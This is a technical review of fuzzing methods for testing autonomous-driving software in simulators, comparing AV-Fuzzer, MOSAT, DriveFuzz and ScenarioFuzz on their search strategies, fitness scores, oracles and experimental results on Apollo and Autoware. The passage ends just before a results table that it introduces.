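In one crash that AV-Fuzzer found, Apollo is following a car that runs into a stationary vehicle and stops dead. Apollo starts to brake 7.3 metres behind it, at 41 km/h, and needs at least 8.75 metres to stop. The safety potential, δ, is 7.3 − 8.75 = −1.45 metres, so braking can no longer prevent the crash. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 km/h the same braking would take about 4.7 metres and δ would be +2.6 metres. A score based on distance would be the same in both situations.

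The 8.75 metres imply a deceleration of about 7.4 metres per second squared, which is emergency braking. With the gentler braking in the formal definition, δ would turn negative sooner, so the search would get a warning even from runs that end safely.

The fuzzer pauses the simulation four times a second to measure δ, and the lowest value in the run becomes the scenario's fitness. Kim and colleagues describe the score as only the distance along the road to the other cars, so the released program may use a cruder measure than the published one.

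AV-Fuzzer's oracle counts a crash only if the ego vehicle failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead or failed to yield to a vehicle with the right of way.

### How the search proceeds

The algorithm starts from random scenarios in which every vehicle starts out safe. Crossover, applied with a probability of 0.4, swaps one car from each of two scenarios, along with its full sequence of speeds and manoeuvres. This keeps a well-timed cut-in intact. If one scenario has a car that brakes in front of Apollo and another has a car that blocks the next lane, a new scenario can have both. Mutation, applied with a probability of 0.3, replaces a randomly chosen manoeuvre with another permitted one. Li and colleagues tried various rates and kept the pair that led to failures soonest.

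Selection works like a roulette wheel on which more dangerous scenarios have wider slots. Li and colleagues give an example of two scenarios with scores of 120 and 95. If the wheel held only these two, the first would be selected 56 percent of the time. Weak scenarios can still be selected because they may contain a manoeuvre that becomes dangerous when combined with different ones.

When a scenario comes close to a failure, the fuzzer suspends the main search and starts a local one. It fills a new population with copies of the near miss, doubles the mutation rate and breeds for five generations. If this produces a more dangerous scenario, that scenario replaces the original when the main search resumes. Li and colleagues estimate that the local fuzzer cuts the mean time per failure by a factor of about 1.8.

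If the current fitness shows no progress over the average of the last five generations, the fuzzer abandons the population and restarts. It generates 1,000 random scenarios and uses the planned manoeuvres to calculate where each car would be at every second. It then compares these paths with those of all earlier scenarios and keeps the candidates that lie farthest from them. None of this requires the simulator. Simulating all 1,000 candidates at 3.6 minutes each would take 60 hours, six times as long as Li and colleagues allowed for the whole search on one road. However, this method selects for new movements of the other cars, and Apollo may respond to two very different paths in the same way.

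### The experiment on Apollo

Li and colleagues tested Apollo 3.5 in the LGSVL simulator on a motorway and an urban road. They compared AV-Fuzzer with a random fuzzer and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, which traffic behaviour brings the car closer to failure. Each method had ten hours per road, enough for about 167 runs.

| Method | Failures, motorway | Failures, urban road | Total | Types found in 200 hours |
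|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Random fuzzer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues say reinforcement learning performs poorly because it needs to encounter the same situation repeatedly. In a detailed simulator, two cars almost never follow the same paths twice, so the program has little to learn from.

The numbers are small, and Li and colleagues report one search per method on each road. If the failures were independent and two methods equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about once in 550 experiments, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about once in ten. The lead over random sampling is therefore much better supported than the lead over reinforcement learning. However, the failures aren't independent, because a genetic algorithm breeds many of them from the same parents. This affects the number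 of failure types less than the number of failures.

Li and colleagues sorted the crashes into types by the vehicles' paths and the likely defect in Apollo:

| Type | What the other cars do | What Apollo does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One overtakes, cuts in close and slows down | Does not anticipate the cut-in and brakes too late |
| 2 | Two slow cars ahead speed up while Apollo is passing them | Keeps to its original long curve between the lanes and hits the second |
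| 3 | One drifts in slowly from the next lane | Fails to predict its path, or tries to overtake across it |
| 4 | The car ahead hits a stationary one and stops dead | Has too little room to stop |
| 5 | Two drive side by side | Takes them for one car in the next lane and accelerates into the other |

These defects lie in different parts of the software. In one crash of the third type, Apollo's prediction module estimated the other car's speed as zero when it was moving at 4.56 metres a second. The second type starts in planning and the fifth in perception. So even a search that moves only two cars tests much of the stack. Li and colleagues also matched the first type to a real accident in Fremont, California, where a Pony.ai test car hit a Tesla that had overtaken it and was merging into its lane.

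### Five types and no more

AV-Fuzzer found all five types within the first 20 hours. Li and colleagues ran it for another 90 hours on each road, and it produced 46 more failures, for a total of 59. All were variants of the same five types, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the search had saturated.

Apollo may have had no other faults of this kind, two cars on these two roads may have been unable to expose them, or the search may have kept returning to regions it had already explored. The 200 hours allowed about 3,300 runs, or only one in 180 billion of the combinations at ten speeds. The 46 repeats do not rule out a sixth type either. Even if each failure were an independent draw, the repeats would exclude only a type that accounts for more than about 6 percent of all failures, at 95 percent confidence.

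A different search on the same road can help to separate these explanations. *MOSAT* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) also tests Apollo with a genetic algorithm, but adds "motif patterns", which are ready-made sequences of manoeuvres likely to trouble the software. The overtaking, cutting in and slowing down of AV-Fuzzer's first type would be one such sequence. MOSAT can insert the whole sequence in a single mutation, whereas AV-Fuzzer has to assemble it one manoeuvre at a time.

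MOSAT also has several objectives, because its scenarios must differ from each other as well as be dangerous. A multi-objective genetic algorithm doesn't have to weight these objectives and combine them into one score. It typically prefers one scenario to another only if the first is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose one run brings the cars within a metre of each other but resembles many earlier runs, while a second brings them only within three metres but in a new way. Each is better on one objective, so the algorithm can keep both. It would prefer the first run to a third that reaches four metres and resembles earlier runs just as closely.

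Tian and colleagues also alternate scenarios from several parallel searches within one long drive, which subjects Apollo to changing disturbances. *MOSAT* exposed eleven types of violation, six more than earlier techniques had found on the same road.

Two other experiments suggest that the extra objectives increase variety without reducing the number of failures. *A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* compares random search with a single-objective and a multi-objective genetic algorithm on three autonomous systems. Both genetic algorithms beat random search, and the multi-objective one produced equally good scenarios and a larger number of unique ones in the same time. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) uses a different search method and adds objectives for feasible and realistic driving.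 The average number of new collision paths per search rose from 381 to 428, but the other cars' actions became less varied, concentrating on hard braking, so whether diversity increased depends on how it is measured.

### Whether the space or the guidance ran out

The best evidence on saturation comes from a newer comparison on Apollo 7.0. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares AV-Fuzzer, MOSAT and its own fuzzer on the same straight road, with two other cars in fixed starting positions. Each fuzzer had 1,600 runs, and the experiment was repeated three times.

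| Average per experiment | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 302 | 266 | 310 |
| Collision types | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Runs until the first collision | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Runs until the last new type | 699 | 802 | 1,045 |

AV-Fuzzer found about as many collisions as the new fuzzer but fewer than half as many types. On this road, its search stalled with at least six more types left to find. The result cannot show what remained undiscovered in Apollo 3.5, and Chen and colleagues sorted the collisions into types by eye. Still, it makes the flat curve of 2020 weak evidence that Apollo had no more faults.

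Chen and colleagues attribute the similar crashes to the fitness function, which scores scenarios by how close they come to a collision. The search therefore keeps the few scenarios that are already near a crash, and these tend to resemble each other. Their descendants crash in the same way, while the search discards scenarios with different hazards before it can develop them.

Their own fuzzer therefore begins by looking for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than near misses. The genetic algorithm maximises the number of conflicts between Apollo and the other cars. The fuzzer also uses weaker cases, with gaps of up to 15 seconds. Suppose Apollo passes a spot after eight seconds and another car passes it after fourteen. The fuzzer raises that car's speed by one metre a second from the start to shorten the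 gap.

After five generations, a second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into crashes. Each mutation changes a car's speed just before the car reaches the chosen spot, for example by making it brake. The score is the average of 3 − Δt over all conflicts, plus 3 − Δt for the conflict with the shortest gap, where Δt is the gap in seconds. Two conflicts with gaps of one and two seconds give 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If a mutation cuts the shorter gap to half a second, the score rises to 1.75 + 2.5 = 4.25.

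A scenario that contains several conflicts can lead to several kinds of crash. In one search, three new kinds appeared in quick succession around the 1,200th run, all from the same parent. Without the first stage, the fuzzer averaged seven kinds instead of eleven. When Chen and colleagues also replaced the targeted mutations with random ones, it found four.

MOSAT's motif patterns gave it the fastest start, but Chen and colleagues think the patterns later held it back, because a fixed combination of moves can lead to only a limited range of crashes. Like varying only two cars, using motifs speeds up the search for the kinds of crashes the designers had in mind.

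### Other ways to describe the traffic

Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti (2024) say in *PAFOT* that AV-Fuzzer spends much of its time bringing the other cars close enough to affect the ego vehicle. They keep AV-Fuzzer's two cars, local fuzzer and restart, but describe each move relative to the ego vehicle, which sits at the centre of an imaginary grid of nine cells, each one car long and one lane wide. A move consists of a target cell and a speed, and a car may go only to a neighbouring cell, so it cannot jump from one side of the grid to the other. The cars therefore stay near the ego vehicle in every scenario. PAFOT found more collisions than other search methods in less simulated time, but they tested it on CARLA's built-in traffic controller instead of a full system such as Apollo.

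All these fuzzers script the other cars, which carry out their moves whatever the ego vehicle does. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that scripted tests miss failures that arise when two vehicles react to each other. In their example, a self-driving car avoids a scripted car, but two self-driving cars with the same starting points and destinations collide. Their multi-objective search therefore puts driving software in every vehicle and maximises the number and variety of interactions. An interaction occurs when a vehicle changes its planned path because of another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. The search also minimises the number of vehicles to keep the tests simple. In experiments with Apollo and a research planner called FrenetiX, it triggered a wider variety of interactions than the previous method for testing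 several such vehicles together.

### What a fixed scene hides

A search that varies only the manoeuvres of a few cars can't find faults that appear only when the rest of the scene changes. Kim and colleagues estimate that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 faults that DriveFuzz found in Autoware, Behavior Agent and the CARLA simulator. They inferred this from AV-Fuzzer's design and did not run it on the same software. The eight faults it could find are collisions with another road user, such as one that cuts in or one driving alongside when the software changes lanes. The faults it would miss include Autoware's failure to respond to traffic lights and stop signs, and a loss of position under bridges.

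Part of the shortfall comes from AV-Fuzzer's oracle, which checks only for collisions between vehicles and would not flag a car that ran a red light. *SimADFuzz* (2024) also counted lane departures and stuck cars as violations, which probably contributed to AV-Fuzzer finding three distinct violations to DriveFuzz's 18 in its six-hour comparison. AV-Fuzzer's cars also cover less of the road than those in Hu and colleagues' fuzzer, which rewards coverage directly.

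Defenders can reply that the scene is fixed only during a search. Li and colleagues let the user choose the road, the actors, their starting states and permitted manoeuvres, and the rules that define safety violations. In *AV-Fuzzer*, GitHub user mfkiwl's reimplementation for Apollo 6.0, the tester defines the scene in a configuration file before starting. Searching many scenes would take a manageable amount of time. Ten hours on each of Kim and colleagues' 40 starting routes would occupy four simulators for just over four days.

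Chen and colleagues' results support this reply for collisions between cars. When they let their fuzzer use the whole San Francisco map, with random starting places and three other cars, it found an average of 13 types instead of 11. Only four types were new, so a single straight road had already been enough to find most of them. But even with the whole map, the search includes puddles or pedestrians only if the tester suspects beforehand that they matter and adds them.

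## Vary the whole scene and follow bad driving, as DriveFuzz does

A tester who decides in advance what to vary can only find faults that those variations trigger. To avoid that choice, Kim and colleagues built DriveFuzz to vary nearly everything outside the car: the route, the weather, the grip of the road surface, and any number of vehicles and pedestrians. DriveFuzz searches this much larger space by scoring how badly the software drives in each run and basing new scenarios on the worst one.

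### The case for a large space

Different parts of a scene test different layers of the software. A new route or actor affects sensing, perception and planning, while a change in the weather affects sensing and perception. Kim and colleagues list only puddles, their name for invisible slippery patches such as black ice, as acting directly on the actuation layer.

A search for so many kinds of faults needs feedback that responds to all of them. Kim and colleagues argue that a fault in any layer eventually affects how the car moves. Speed, acceleration and direction can therefore reveal a perception fault as well as a steering fault.

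DriveFuzz's attacker model limits what the fuzzer may vary. The attacker can control ordinary objects and places, but cannot plug a device into the car, run code on it remotely or send false signals to its sensors. For example, an attacker might share a map link to a destination that no road reaches, and Autoware then plans a path that the car cannot follow. Such situations can also arise by accident, so the failures matter even to developers who are not worried about attackers.

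### Forty empty routes

Kim and colleagues built their seeds from the maps that come with CARLA, using five common kinds of road: urban streets, motorways, interchanges, junctions and roundabouts. For each kind, a program repeatedly picked two random waypoints nearby as the start and destination until it had eight usable routes. Each of the 40 seeds is just a route in sunny weather, with no traffic or puddles.

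Before fuzzing a route, DriveFuzz checks that the driving software can complete it with nothing added. If the software fails, DriveFuzz discards the route and draws another. Any later failure therefore happens on a route the software has already completed, after the fuzzer has added something to it. The addition may not be the cause, though, because a traffic light that was green in the trial drive may be red the next time.

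Making seeds this way requires no knowledge of traffic or of the software under test. Wang and colleagues, who developed ScenarioFuzz, object to this random placement.

### What DriveFuzz adds to the road

DriveFuzz fills the empty road with actors and puddles. For a new actor, it randomly chooses a vehicle or a pedestrian, a start, a destination, a target speed and one of four ways of moving:

| Movement | What the actor does |
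|---|---|
| Autopilot | Obeys all traffic rules, with exact information about the surrounding traffic |
| Manoeuvre | Carries out a list of moves, such as a change to the left lane, each for a set time |
| Linear | Heads straight for its destination and ignores traffic and rules |
| Immobile | Stays where it is |

Later mutations can change an actor's start, destination and speed, but not its type, such as pedestrian, or its kind of movement, such as linear. The fuzzer can also change the position, size and friction of puddles, and the eight weather settings.

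A tester can restrict the additions by choosing one of four strategies, or let the fuzzer switch between them at random. Kim and colleagues list 30 new faults in Autoware and Behavior Agent. For each strategy, the last column of the table shows how many of these faults they list under only that strategy.

| Strategy | What it adds | What it tests | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial manoeuvres | Nearby vehicles that change lanes, for example to cut in | Reactions to aggressive drivers | 3 |
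| Congestion | Autopilot actors | Dense but lawful traffic | 1 |
| Entropy | Linear or immobile actors | Reckless drivers, careless pedestrians and obstacles | 4 |
| Instability | Puddles | Control of the car when it loses grip | 2 |

They list the other 20 faults under all four strategies. For those, the kind of object on the road evidently mattered little.

DriveFuzz keeps its scenarios physically possible by restricting starting positions and capping speeds. Because of the position rules, it needs an average of 300 retries to produce each valid scenario. In their conference talk, Kim and colleagues gave five metres as an example of the spacing between actors.

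The constraints also prevent some crashes that no driver could avoid. A pedestrian cannot wait at the kerb until the car is close and then leap in front of it, because none of the four movements includes waiting and the pedestrian speed cap (six miles an hour, for example) rules out the leap. But a linear vehicle can still drive into the side of the ego vehicle. The vehicle speed cap also excludes real dangers, because at 20 miles an hour (32 km/h) no actor can overtake at motorway speed and cut in, as the cars in AV-Fuzzer can.

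### One element at a time

DriveFuzz works on one seed at a time. In each cycle, it adds one actor or puddle to the scenario, makes several variants by mutating the new element or the weather, and simulates them all. If an oracle flags a run, the fuzzer saves the scenario and the recorded data for the developers. If no variant causes a failure, the fuzzer keeps the one with the worst driving and adds the next element to it. After a set number of cycles without a failure, it moves on to the next seed.

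Kim and colleagues give an example in their talk of four variants with scores of 100, 100, 100 and 88, where a lower score means worse driving. The fuzzer keeps the fourth variant, and mutating it further leads to a collision. If a seed gets five cycles of four variants each, the fuzzer does at most 20 runs for that seed, which take 50 minutes at the average of 150 seconds a run.

This schedule makes the large space easier to search. A scenario with three linear actors and two puddles has 33 parameters, but DriveFuzz never searches all of them at once. A cycle that adds a linear actor varies that actor's five parameters and the eight weather settings, 13 in all, and keeps everything added in earlier cycles fixed.

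The disadvantage is that the fuzzer scores each element before adding the next. Suppose a collision happens only if a parked van hides a pedestrian. The van alone doesn't affect the driving, so the score can't guide the fuzzer to keep it where it would hide a pedestrian who might be added later. DriveFuzz also has no crossover, so it cannot combine a well-placed van from one scenario with a well-timed pedestrian from another.

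### The driving quality score

Kim and colleagues base their score on what is known about human drivers. They cite US government reports that attribute 52 percent of fatal accidents with known causes to reckless or clumsy driving. Car insurers also count hard braking, acceleration and turning when they set premiums. The score starts at zero and falls with every sign of bad driving:

score = −(ha + hb + ht + os + us + c/md)

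The first five terms count the simulation frames in which the car does the following:

| Term | What the car does | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ha | Accelerates hard | Forward acceleration of at least 0.6 g |
| hb | Brakes hard | Deceleration of at least 0.6 g |
| ht | Turns hard | Steering angle of at least 20 degrees, and sideways speed divided by steering angle of at least 0.18 |
| os | Oversteers | Oversteer level of at least 0.4 |
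| us | Understeers | Understeer level of at least 0.4 |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. A car braking at 0.6 g stops from 60 miles an hour in less than five seconds. A car oversteers when its rear tyres lose grip and it turns more than the driver intended, and understeers when its front tyres lose grip and it turns less.

DriveFuzz measures the two kinds of slipping with fuzzy logic, which treats a statement such as "the car is oversteering" as true to some degree between 0 and 1. It calculates that degree from the steering angle, the forward speed, the sideways acceleration and how fast the car is rotating. An exact physical model would be more accurate, but it would need details of each vehicle and its tyres.

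In the last term, md is the smallest distance to any other actor during the run, and c is a coefficient the user can set. Kim and colleagues gave all factors equal weight to avoid favouring any kind of failure, which suggests c = 1. *SimADFuzz* also gives the distance term without a coefficient.

Two invented runs show how the score works. In both variants of the same scenario, a pedestrian crosses the road before a bend. In run A, the pedestrian steps out late, and the car brakes hard and stops 40 centimetres away. In run B, the pedestrian crosses early and is never closer than four metres. The car doesn't have to slow down, so it enters the bend too fast and its front tyres slip. The simulator produces 20 frames a second, as in the *SimADFuzz* experiments, and c is 1.

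| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames of hard acceleration | 0 | 0 |
| Frames of hard braking | 12 | 0 |
| Frames of hard turning | 0 | 14 |
| Frames of oversteer | 0 | 0 |
| Frames of understeer | 0 | 16 |
| Smallest distance | 0.4 m | 4 m |
| c/md | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Score | −14.5 | −30.25 |

DriveFuzz would keep run B and drop the run that nearly killed a pedestrian.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

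The example has this result because five terms count frames and the sixth, the distance term, does not. A second of hard braking adds 20 points, and the distance term would add as much only if the car came within five centimetres of another actor. Run A would rank as more dangerous only if c were greater than 8.

The slip in run B also counts twice, because a frame can qualify as both a hard turn and understeer. Equal weights therefore tend to favour scenarios where the car loses grip. Counting each episode once, however long it lasts, would reverse the order, with run A scoring −3.5 and run B −2.25.

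The total can also grow with the length of the route, since a longer drive has more frames in which something can go wrong. This is less of a problem because DriveFuzz compares only variants from the same cycle, which all follow the same route. If the software always drives badly around a certain bend, that bend adds about the same number of points to each variant and has little effect on the comparison.

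It cancels out completely only if the simulator gives the same result every time, and Kim and colleagues found that CARLA occasionally does not. If the car slips for three more frames in one run than in another for reasons unrelated to the mutation, that difference outweighs a near miss at 40 centimetres.

*SafePlanner* (2026) uses a score that does not grow with the length of the run. It averages three quantities over all frames, each with its own weight: the distance to the other vehicle, the distance from the centre of the lane, and the angle between the car and the lane. But averages can hide brief dangers. If another vehicle is 30 metres away for 99 seconds and one metre away for one second, the average distance is still 29.7 metres.

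*SimADFuzz* raises the related objection that DriveFuzz's score discards when and where things happen. In its example, a car going straight on at a T-junction brakes twice, first five metres from a car turning left and then seven metres from one turning right. The score includes both brakings but only the five-metre distance, even though the second encounter might be the more promising one to mutate.

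### The oracles

The score applies only to runs that pass DriveFuzz's three oracles, which check for collisions, traffic violations and a car that stands still. Collisions helped reveal 76 percent of the faults, and traffic violations helped reveal 60 percent. These shares overlap because the same fault can cause a lane departure in one scenario and a crash in another.

Kim and colleagues tested the oracles by deliberately introducing driving errors. To test the red-light rule, for example, they switched off traffic light detection. In 100 scenarios for each of five rules, the oracles raised no false alarms and missed only four failures, all lane departures, because of a known problem with CARLA's sensor. But the introduced errors were obvious, so the test shows little about how well the oracles judge borderline cases.

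Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) reran DriveFuzz on Autoware for *Bug2Scenario*, and 169 of 1,000 runs triggered an oracle. They checked these 169 by hand, disagreeing with DriveFuzz's labels in 13 cases and remaining uncertain in 19.

Yang, Zhou and Chen report in *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* that DriveFuzz's released program has a default limit of 20 seconds for a stationary car instead of 60, which makes long but harmless waits more likely to count as failures. The program's red-light rule flags a car that never nearly stops in the zone before the light, so a car that stops briefly and then drives through on red would pass.

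### What a week of fuzzing found

Kim and colleagues found 34 faults in a week of fuzzing: 18 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and three in CARLA itself. All but one of the Autoware faults were new. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed ten of the 33 new faults, eight in Autoware and two in CARLA. The 30 new faults in the driving software were spread over all four layers:

| Layer | Autoware | Behavior Agent |
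|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 | 0 |
| Perception | 6 | 2 |
| Planning | 8 | 9 |
| Actuation | 2 | 2 |

Twenty-two were logic errors, two were bad settings, and six were missing features. Neither program, for example, has a feature for avoiding vehicles that approach from the side or from behind.

To trace a failure to its cause, Kim and colleagues replayed the recorded messages between the software's modules and checked each layer by hand. They asked whether the sensors had read the surroundings accurately, perception had interpreted the readings correctly, the planner had found a feasible path, and the controls had followed it.

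One Autoware fault shows why DriveFuzz tests the layers together. Autoware steers towards a point some distance ahead on its planned path, which smooths the drive, but the default minimum distance to this point is too large. When the car enters a sharp right-hand bend slowly, it aims past the bend and cuts across the kerb. The car is now off its planned path, and the perception layer fails to identify the fences and street lights in its way, so the car hits them. A bad setting in the actuation layer has thus caused a failure in the perception layer. Testing the controller alone could show the car leaving its path, but not that the rest of the software fails to prevent the crash.

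A fault in Behavior Agent gives the best support for the driving score. When the car's wheels slip on a puddle, they spin without moving the car any faster. The controller measures only that the car is below its target speed, so it applies more power. When the tyres reach dry road, they grip again and the car shoots forward out of control. Real cars have electronic stability control to prevent this, but Behavior Agent doesn't. In their talk, Kim and colleagues also blame the other layers, because perception doesn't detect the puddle and the planner doesn't allow for the slipping.

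DriveFuzz found this fault by repeatedly choosing the puddle positions that caused the most oversteer and hard acceleration, until the car went out of control. The scenario needs no other vehicle, so a fuzzer that uses only the distance between cars as feedback would have had nothing to guide its search.

Some failures were caused by the simulator, CARLA, rather than the driving software. In one run, Autoware left its path on a left turn and crashed into a building. According to the recorded commands, Autoware had been steering further and further to the left, but CARLA had not applied the steering properly. One of CARLA's maps also listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as an ordinary lane.

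Varying the route helped DriveFuzz the most, because 19 of the 30 faults depended on where the car drove. The eight weather settings made no difference to the other 11 faults.

### What the feedback contributed

DriveFuzz found 34 faults, but that alone doesn't show that the score helped. Kim and colleagues therefore compared DriveFuzz with a version that mutates scenarios without using the score. They ran each version on Autoware three times, for six hours each time, always from the same seed. The fuzzer found an average of 19 failures with the score and 10 without it.

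Because the two versions differed only in the feedback, this is fairly direct evidence that following bad driving leads to more failures. But all 19 failures came from three faults in Autoware, which could not avoid vehicles approaching from the front, the side or behind. The seed had also already exposed one of the three. In their talk, Kim and colleagues say that feedback revealed about twice as many bugs, but the experiment shows only that feedback triggered known bugs about twice as often.

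Three repeats per method is also a small sample. Even if every guided search found more failures than every unguided one, chance alone would separate two equally good methods this completely in about one in ten experiments.

However, the choice of faults may have put the feedback at a disadvantage, because all three depend on a single attribute, the other vehicle's path. Random mutation finds such faults fairly easily, and the idealised calculation for 33 parameters suggests that guidance helps mainly when four or more parameters have to be right. A comparison on harder faults might show a larger advantage, but six hours at 150 seconds a run allows only about 144 runs on one simulator, too few to expect to find many such faults.

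Speeding up DriveFuzz's own calculations would hardly increase the number of runs. Everything except the simulation takes only about nine seconds per run, and eliminating that time would allow about nine more runs in six hours.

### Dangerous runs that look smooth

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a search guided by the score can get stuck in a local optimum, a scenario in which the car drives worse than in all close variants but never fails. Meanwhile, the search can miss faults elsewhere. Abandoning a seed after a set number of cycles limits the time lost, but the fuzzer then discards everything it has built on that seed.

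The other weakness is that some dangerous driving is smooth. Suppose someone paints a false curved lane on a straight road. The car may follow it gently onto the pavement without hard braking, sharp turning or slipping. The score stays good until the car fails, so it can't guide the fuzzer towards the failure. Kim and colleagues suggest also measuring how closely the car keeps to its original plan.

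The problem may be more common than this example implies. Hard braking usually means that the software has detected a danger, though rather late. If it doesn't detect the danger at all, it doesn't brake. Autoware, for instance, overlooks small objects on the road and drives towards them as if the road were empty. Until it hits one, only the distance term can reflect the danger, and that term has the least influence on the score.

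The analogy with insurance may not hold for software. A human driver who often brakes hard is probably inattentive, and inattentive drivers have more accidents. But a program can make the same perception error every time and otherwise drive smoothly.

### When the search keeps finding the same failure

More recent experiments suggest that DriveFuzz spends much of its time on frequent, less serious failures. Of the 169 failing runs that Cao and colleagues recorded, 150 involved a red light, 76 a lane departure, 23 a collision and ten a stationary car, with some runs counted more than once. Since Autoware was already known to have trouble recognising traffic lights in CARLA, a single fault may account for most of the red-light violations. The connection to the simulator may also have caused some of them. Yang and colleagues switched off their own red-light check for Autoware because its traffic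 light module was not fully compatible with CARLA.

Yang and colleagues compared DriveFuzz with four other fuzzers on InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, running four ten-hour searches with each fuzzer. DriveFuzz found the most scenarios with lane departures, 176, but only ten of them also led to a collision. ScenarioFuzz found 163 scenarios with lane departures, of which 29 also led to a collision. TM-Fuzzer, which adds and removes traffic around the car during the run, found 148, of which 29 also led to a collision.

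They attribute the difference partly to how DriveFuzz selects scenarios. Once a run contains a violation, the program picks that scenario for further mutation regardless of its score. A scenario in which the car briefly crosses a line can therefore take priority over one in which it narrowly misses a lorry. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the rule. They had also developed a competing fuzzer, *SimADFuzz*, but did not include it in this comparison.

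The other cause they suggest is that DriveFuzz never changes the ego vehicle's route while it works on a seed. The faults that Kim and colleagues found support this concern, since most of them depended on where the car drove. Their week of fuzzing allowed about 16,000 runs, or about 200 for each of the 40 routes in each of the two driving programs. But adding traffic can't reveal a fault under a bridge if none of the routes goes under one.

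## Take starting scenarios from the road map, as ScenarioFuzz does

Kim and colleagues started DriveFuzz from 40 random routes and relied on mutation from there. Wang and colleagues argue that random starting points waste much of the simulator's time, and that the map can supply better ones with almost no extra effort. Their fuzzer, ScenarioFuzz, extracts junctions and stretches of road from the simulator's map, along with the paths traffic can take through them, and searches only those places. Hand-made scenario libraries also keep a search focused, but they take a lot of work to build and cover only what their designers thought of.

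### Long routes and misplaced actors

Two random points on a map can be close in a straight line but far apart by road, because the car may have to drive around several blocks to reach a point on the other side of the street. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they built a common set of starting scenarios for five fuzzers. They kept each start and destination between 100 and 200 metres apart in a straight line, but the routes were up to 1,437 metres long, and the average lengths in their four sets ranged from 361 to 540 metres.

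Traffic is a second source of waste. DriveFuzz places other road users within a set distance of the car's starting point, so on a long route the car may leave most of them behind early. Its placement rules also allow positions that don't make sense as traffic. Wang and colleagues show actors in places where they don't belong, and one with a destination it cannot reach, which can make it lose its way and crash. In their experiment, DriveFuzz's collisions were mostly with static structures. They also saw it get stuck repeatedly mutating useless scenarios.

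The criticism of the routes is a little unfair to Kim and colleagues, who picked both ends of each route near the same road feature. Their runs averaged 150 seconds, compared with 393 on Autoware and 247 on Behavior Agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Different hardware may explain part of the gap, but Wang and colleagues' routes were probably longer too, which would make their DriveFuzz baseline weaker than the original.

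### Crawling the map

ScenarioFuzz builds its seeds with a program called a map crawler, which reads the map's OpenDRIVE file. OpenDRIVE is a standard format that describes every lane and the lanes it connects to. The crawler builds a graph of waypoints, which are points along the lanes, and links each waypoint to those a car can reach next. CARLA has a function that returns this graph. For other simulators, the tester can build it from the file's predecessor and successor entries.

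The crawler then divides the graph into places. It first groups traffic lights that stand close together, such as the four lights of a crossroads, and collects the waypoints nearest to each group. It then groups the remaining waypoints by location, which gives the places without lights. Starting with the lights makes the crawler less likely to cut a junction in half or merge it with the road next to it.

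Next, the crawler finds the waypoint with the most connections in each place and uses it to classify the road type, such as a crossroads or T-junction. It lists the feasible paths through the place, calculates the place's centre, and records nearby signs and lane-change rules. Each place becomes one seed, and fuzzing researchers call the full set of seeds a corpus. Crawling five CARLA maps took 223 seconds, less time than an average DriveFuzz run on Behavior Agent.

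These starting scenarios contain no traffic at first, like DriveFuzz's seeds, but each comes with a list of sensible waypoints and paths. When the fuzzer mutates a scenario, it chooses from that list. The ego vehicle and the other vehicles each start at one of the waypoints and follow one of the paths. A tester can also narrow the search to one map, one type of road or places with traffic lights.

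### Random values first, then their neighbours

ScenarioFuzz works on a seed for up to three cycles. In the first cycle, it draws every value at random: the car's route through the place, the number and type of actors, their paths and speeds, the puddles and the weather. If none of the runs fails, it picks the scenario with the worst driving, as measured by DriveFuzz's score, and draws new values within five steps of that scenario's values. A step is one option in a list or one unit of precision for a continuous value.

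Suppose the fuzzer varies only two values at a T-junction: the speed of a crossing car, from 3 to 10 metres a second in steps of 0.5, and the fog, from 0 to 100 in steps of 1. The first cycle gives these invented results:

| Scenario | Speed of the crossing car | Fog | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m/s | 71 | −3 |
| B | 8.0 m/s | 20 | −26 |
| C | 5.5 m/s | 48 | −9 |

The software drives worst in scenario B, so the second cycle draws speeds from 5.5 to 10 and fog from 15 to 25. Suppose the software fails only when the other car drives at 8.5 or 9 metres a second and the fog is from 22 to 25. The chance of drawing a failing scenario at random from the full ranges is 2/15 × 4/101, or one in 189. With the narrower ranges around B, it rises to 2/10 × 4/11, or about one in 14.

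If there is another failure at a fog level of 60, this search won't find it. The second and third cycles can move a value by at most ten steps in total, so the failures the search can reach depend on the random draws in the first cycle. They also depend on the step size, because five steps cover most of a short list of options but only a small part of a finely divided range.

Each cycle has at most three runs, so a seed gets at most nine. The full version generates 100 variants per cycle and uses a neural network to pick the three it will simulate. When a run produces a failure, ScenarioFuzz immediately stops testing that seed, saves the scenario, and may put the seed back in the queue. It limits how often it reuses each seed so that an easy junction can't dominate the search. After nine runs without a failure, it moves on to the next seed.

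Wang and colleagues tested the two-stage mutation separately in six-hour searches on Autoware. When they used random values throughout, the search found failures more slowly and sometimes stopped finding new ones, for example around the third hour.

### Three versions on six driving systems

To find out how much the corpus contributes, Wang and colleagues compared DriveFuzz, DriveFuzz with the map corpus, and the complete ScenarioFuzz. They ran each version five times on Autoware, on CARLA's two simple driving programs (Basic Agent and Behavior Agent), and on three end-to-end drivers from research groups (LAV, NEAT and TransFuser). Each run lasted about six hours, or about twelve on NEAT because it is slow. The table gives averages over the five runs.

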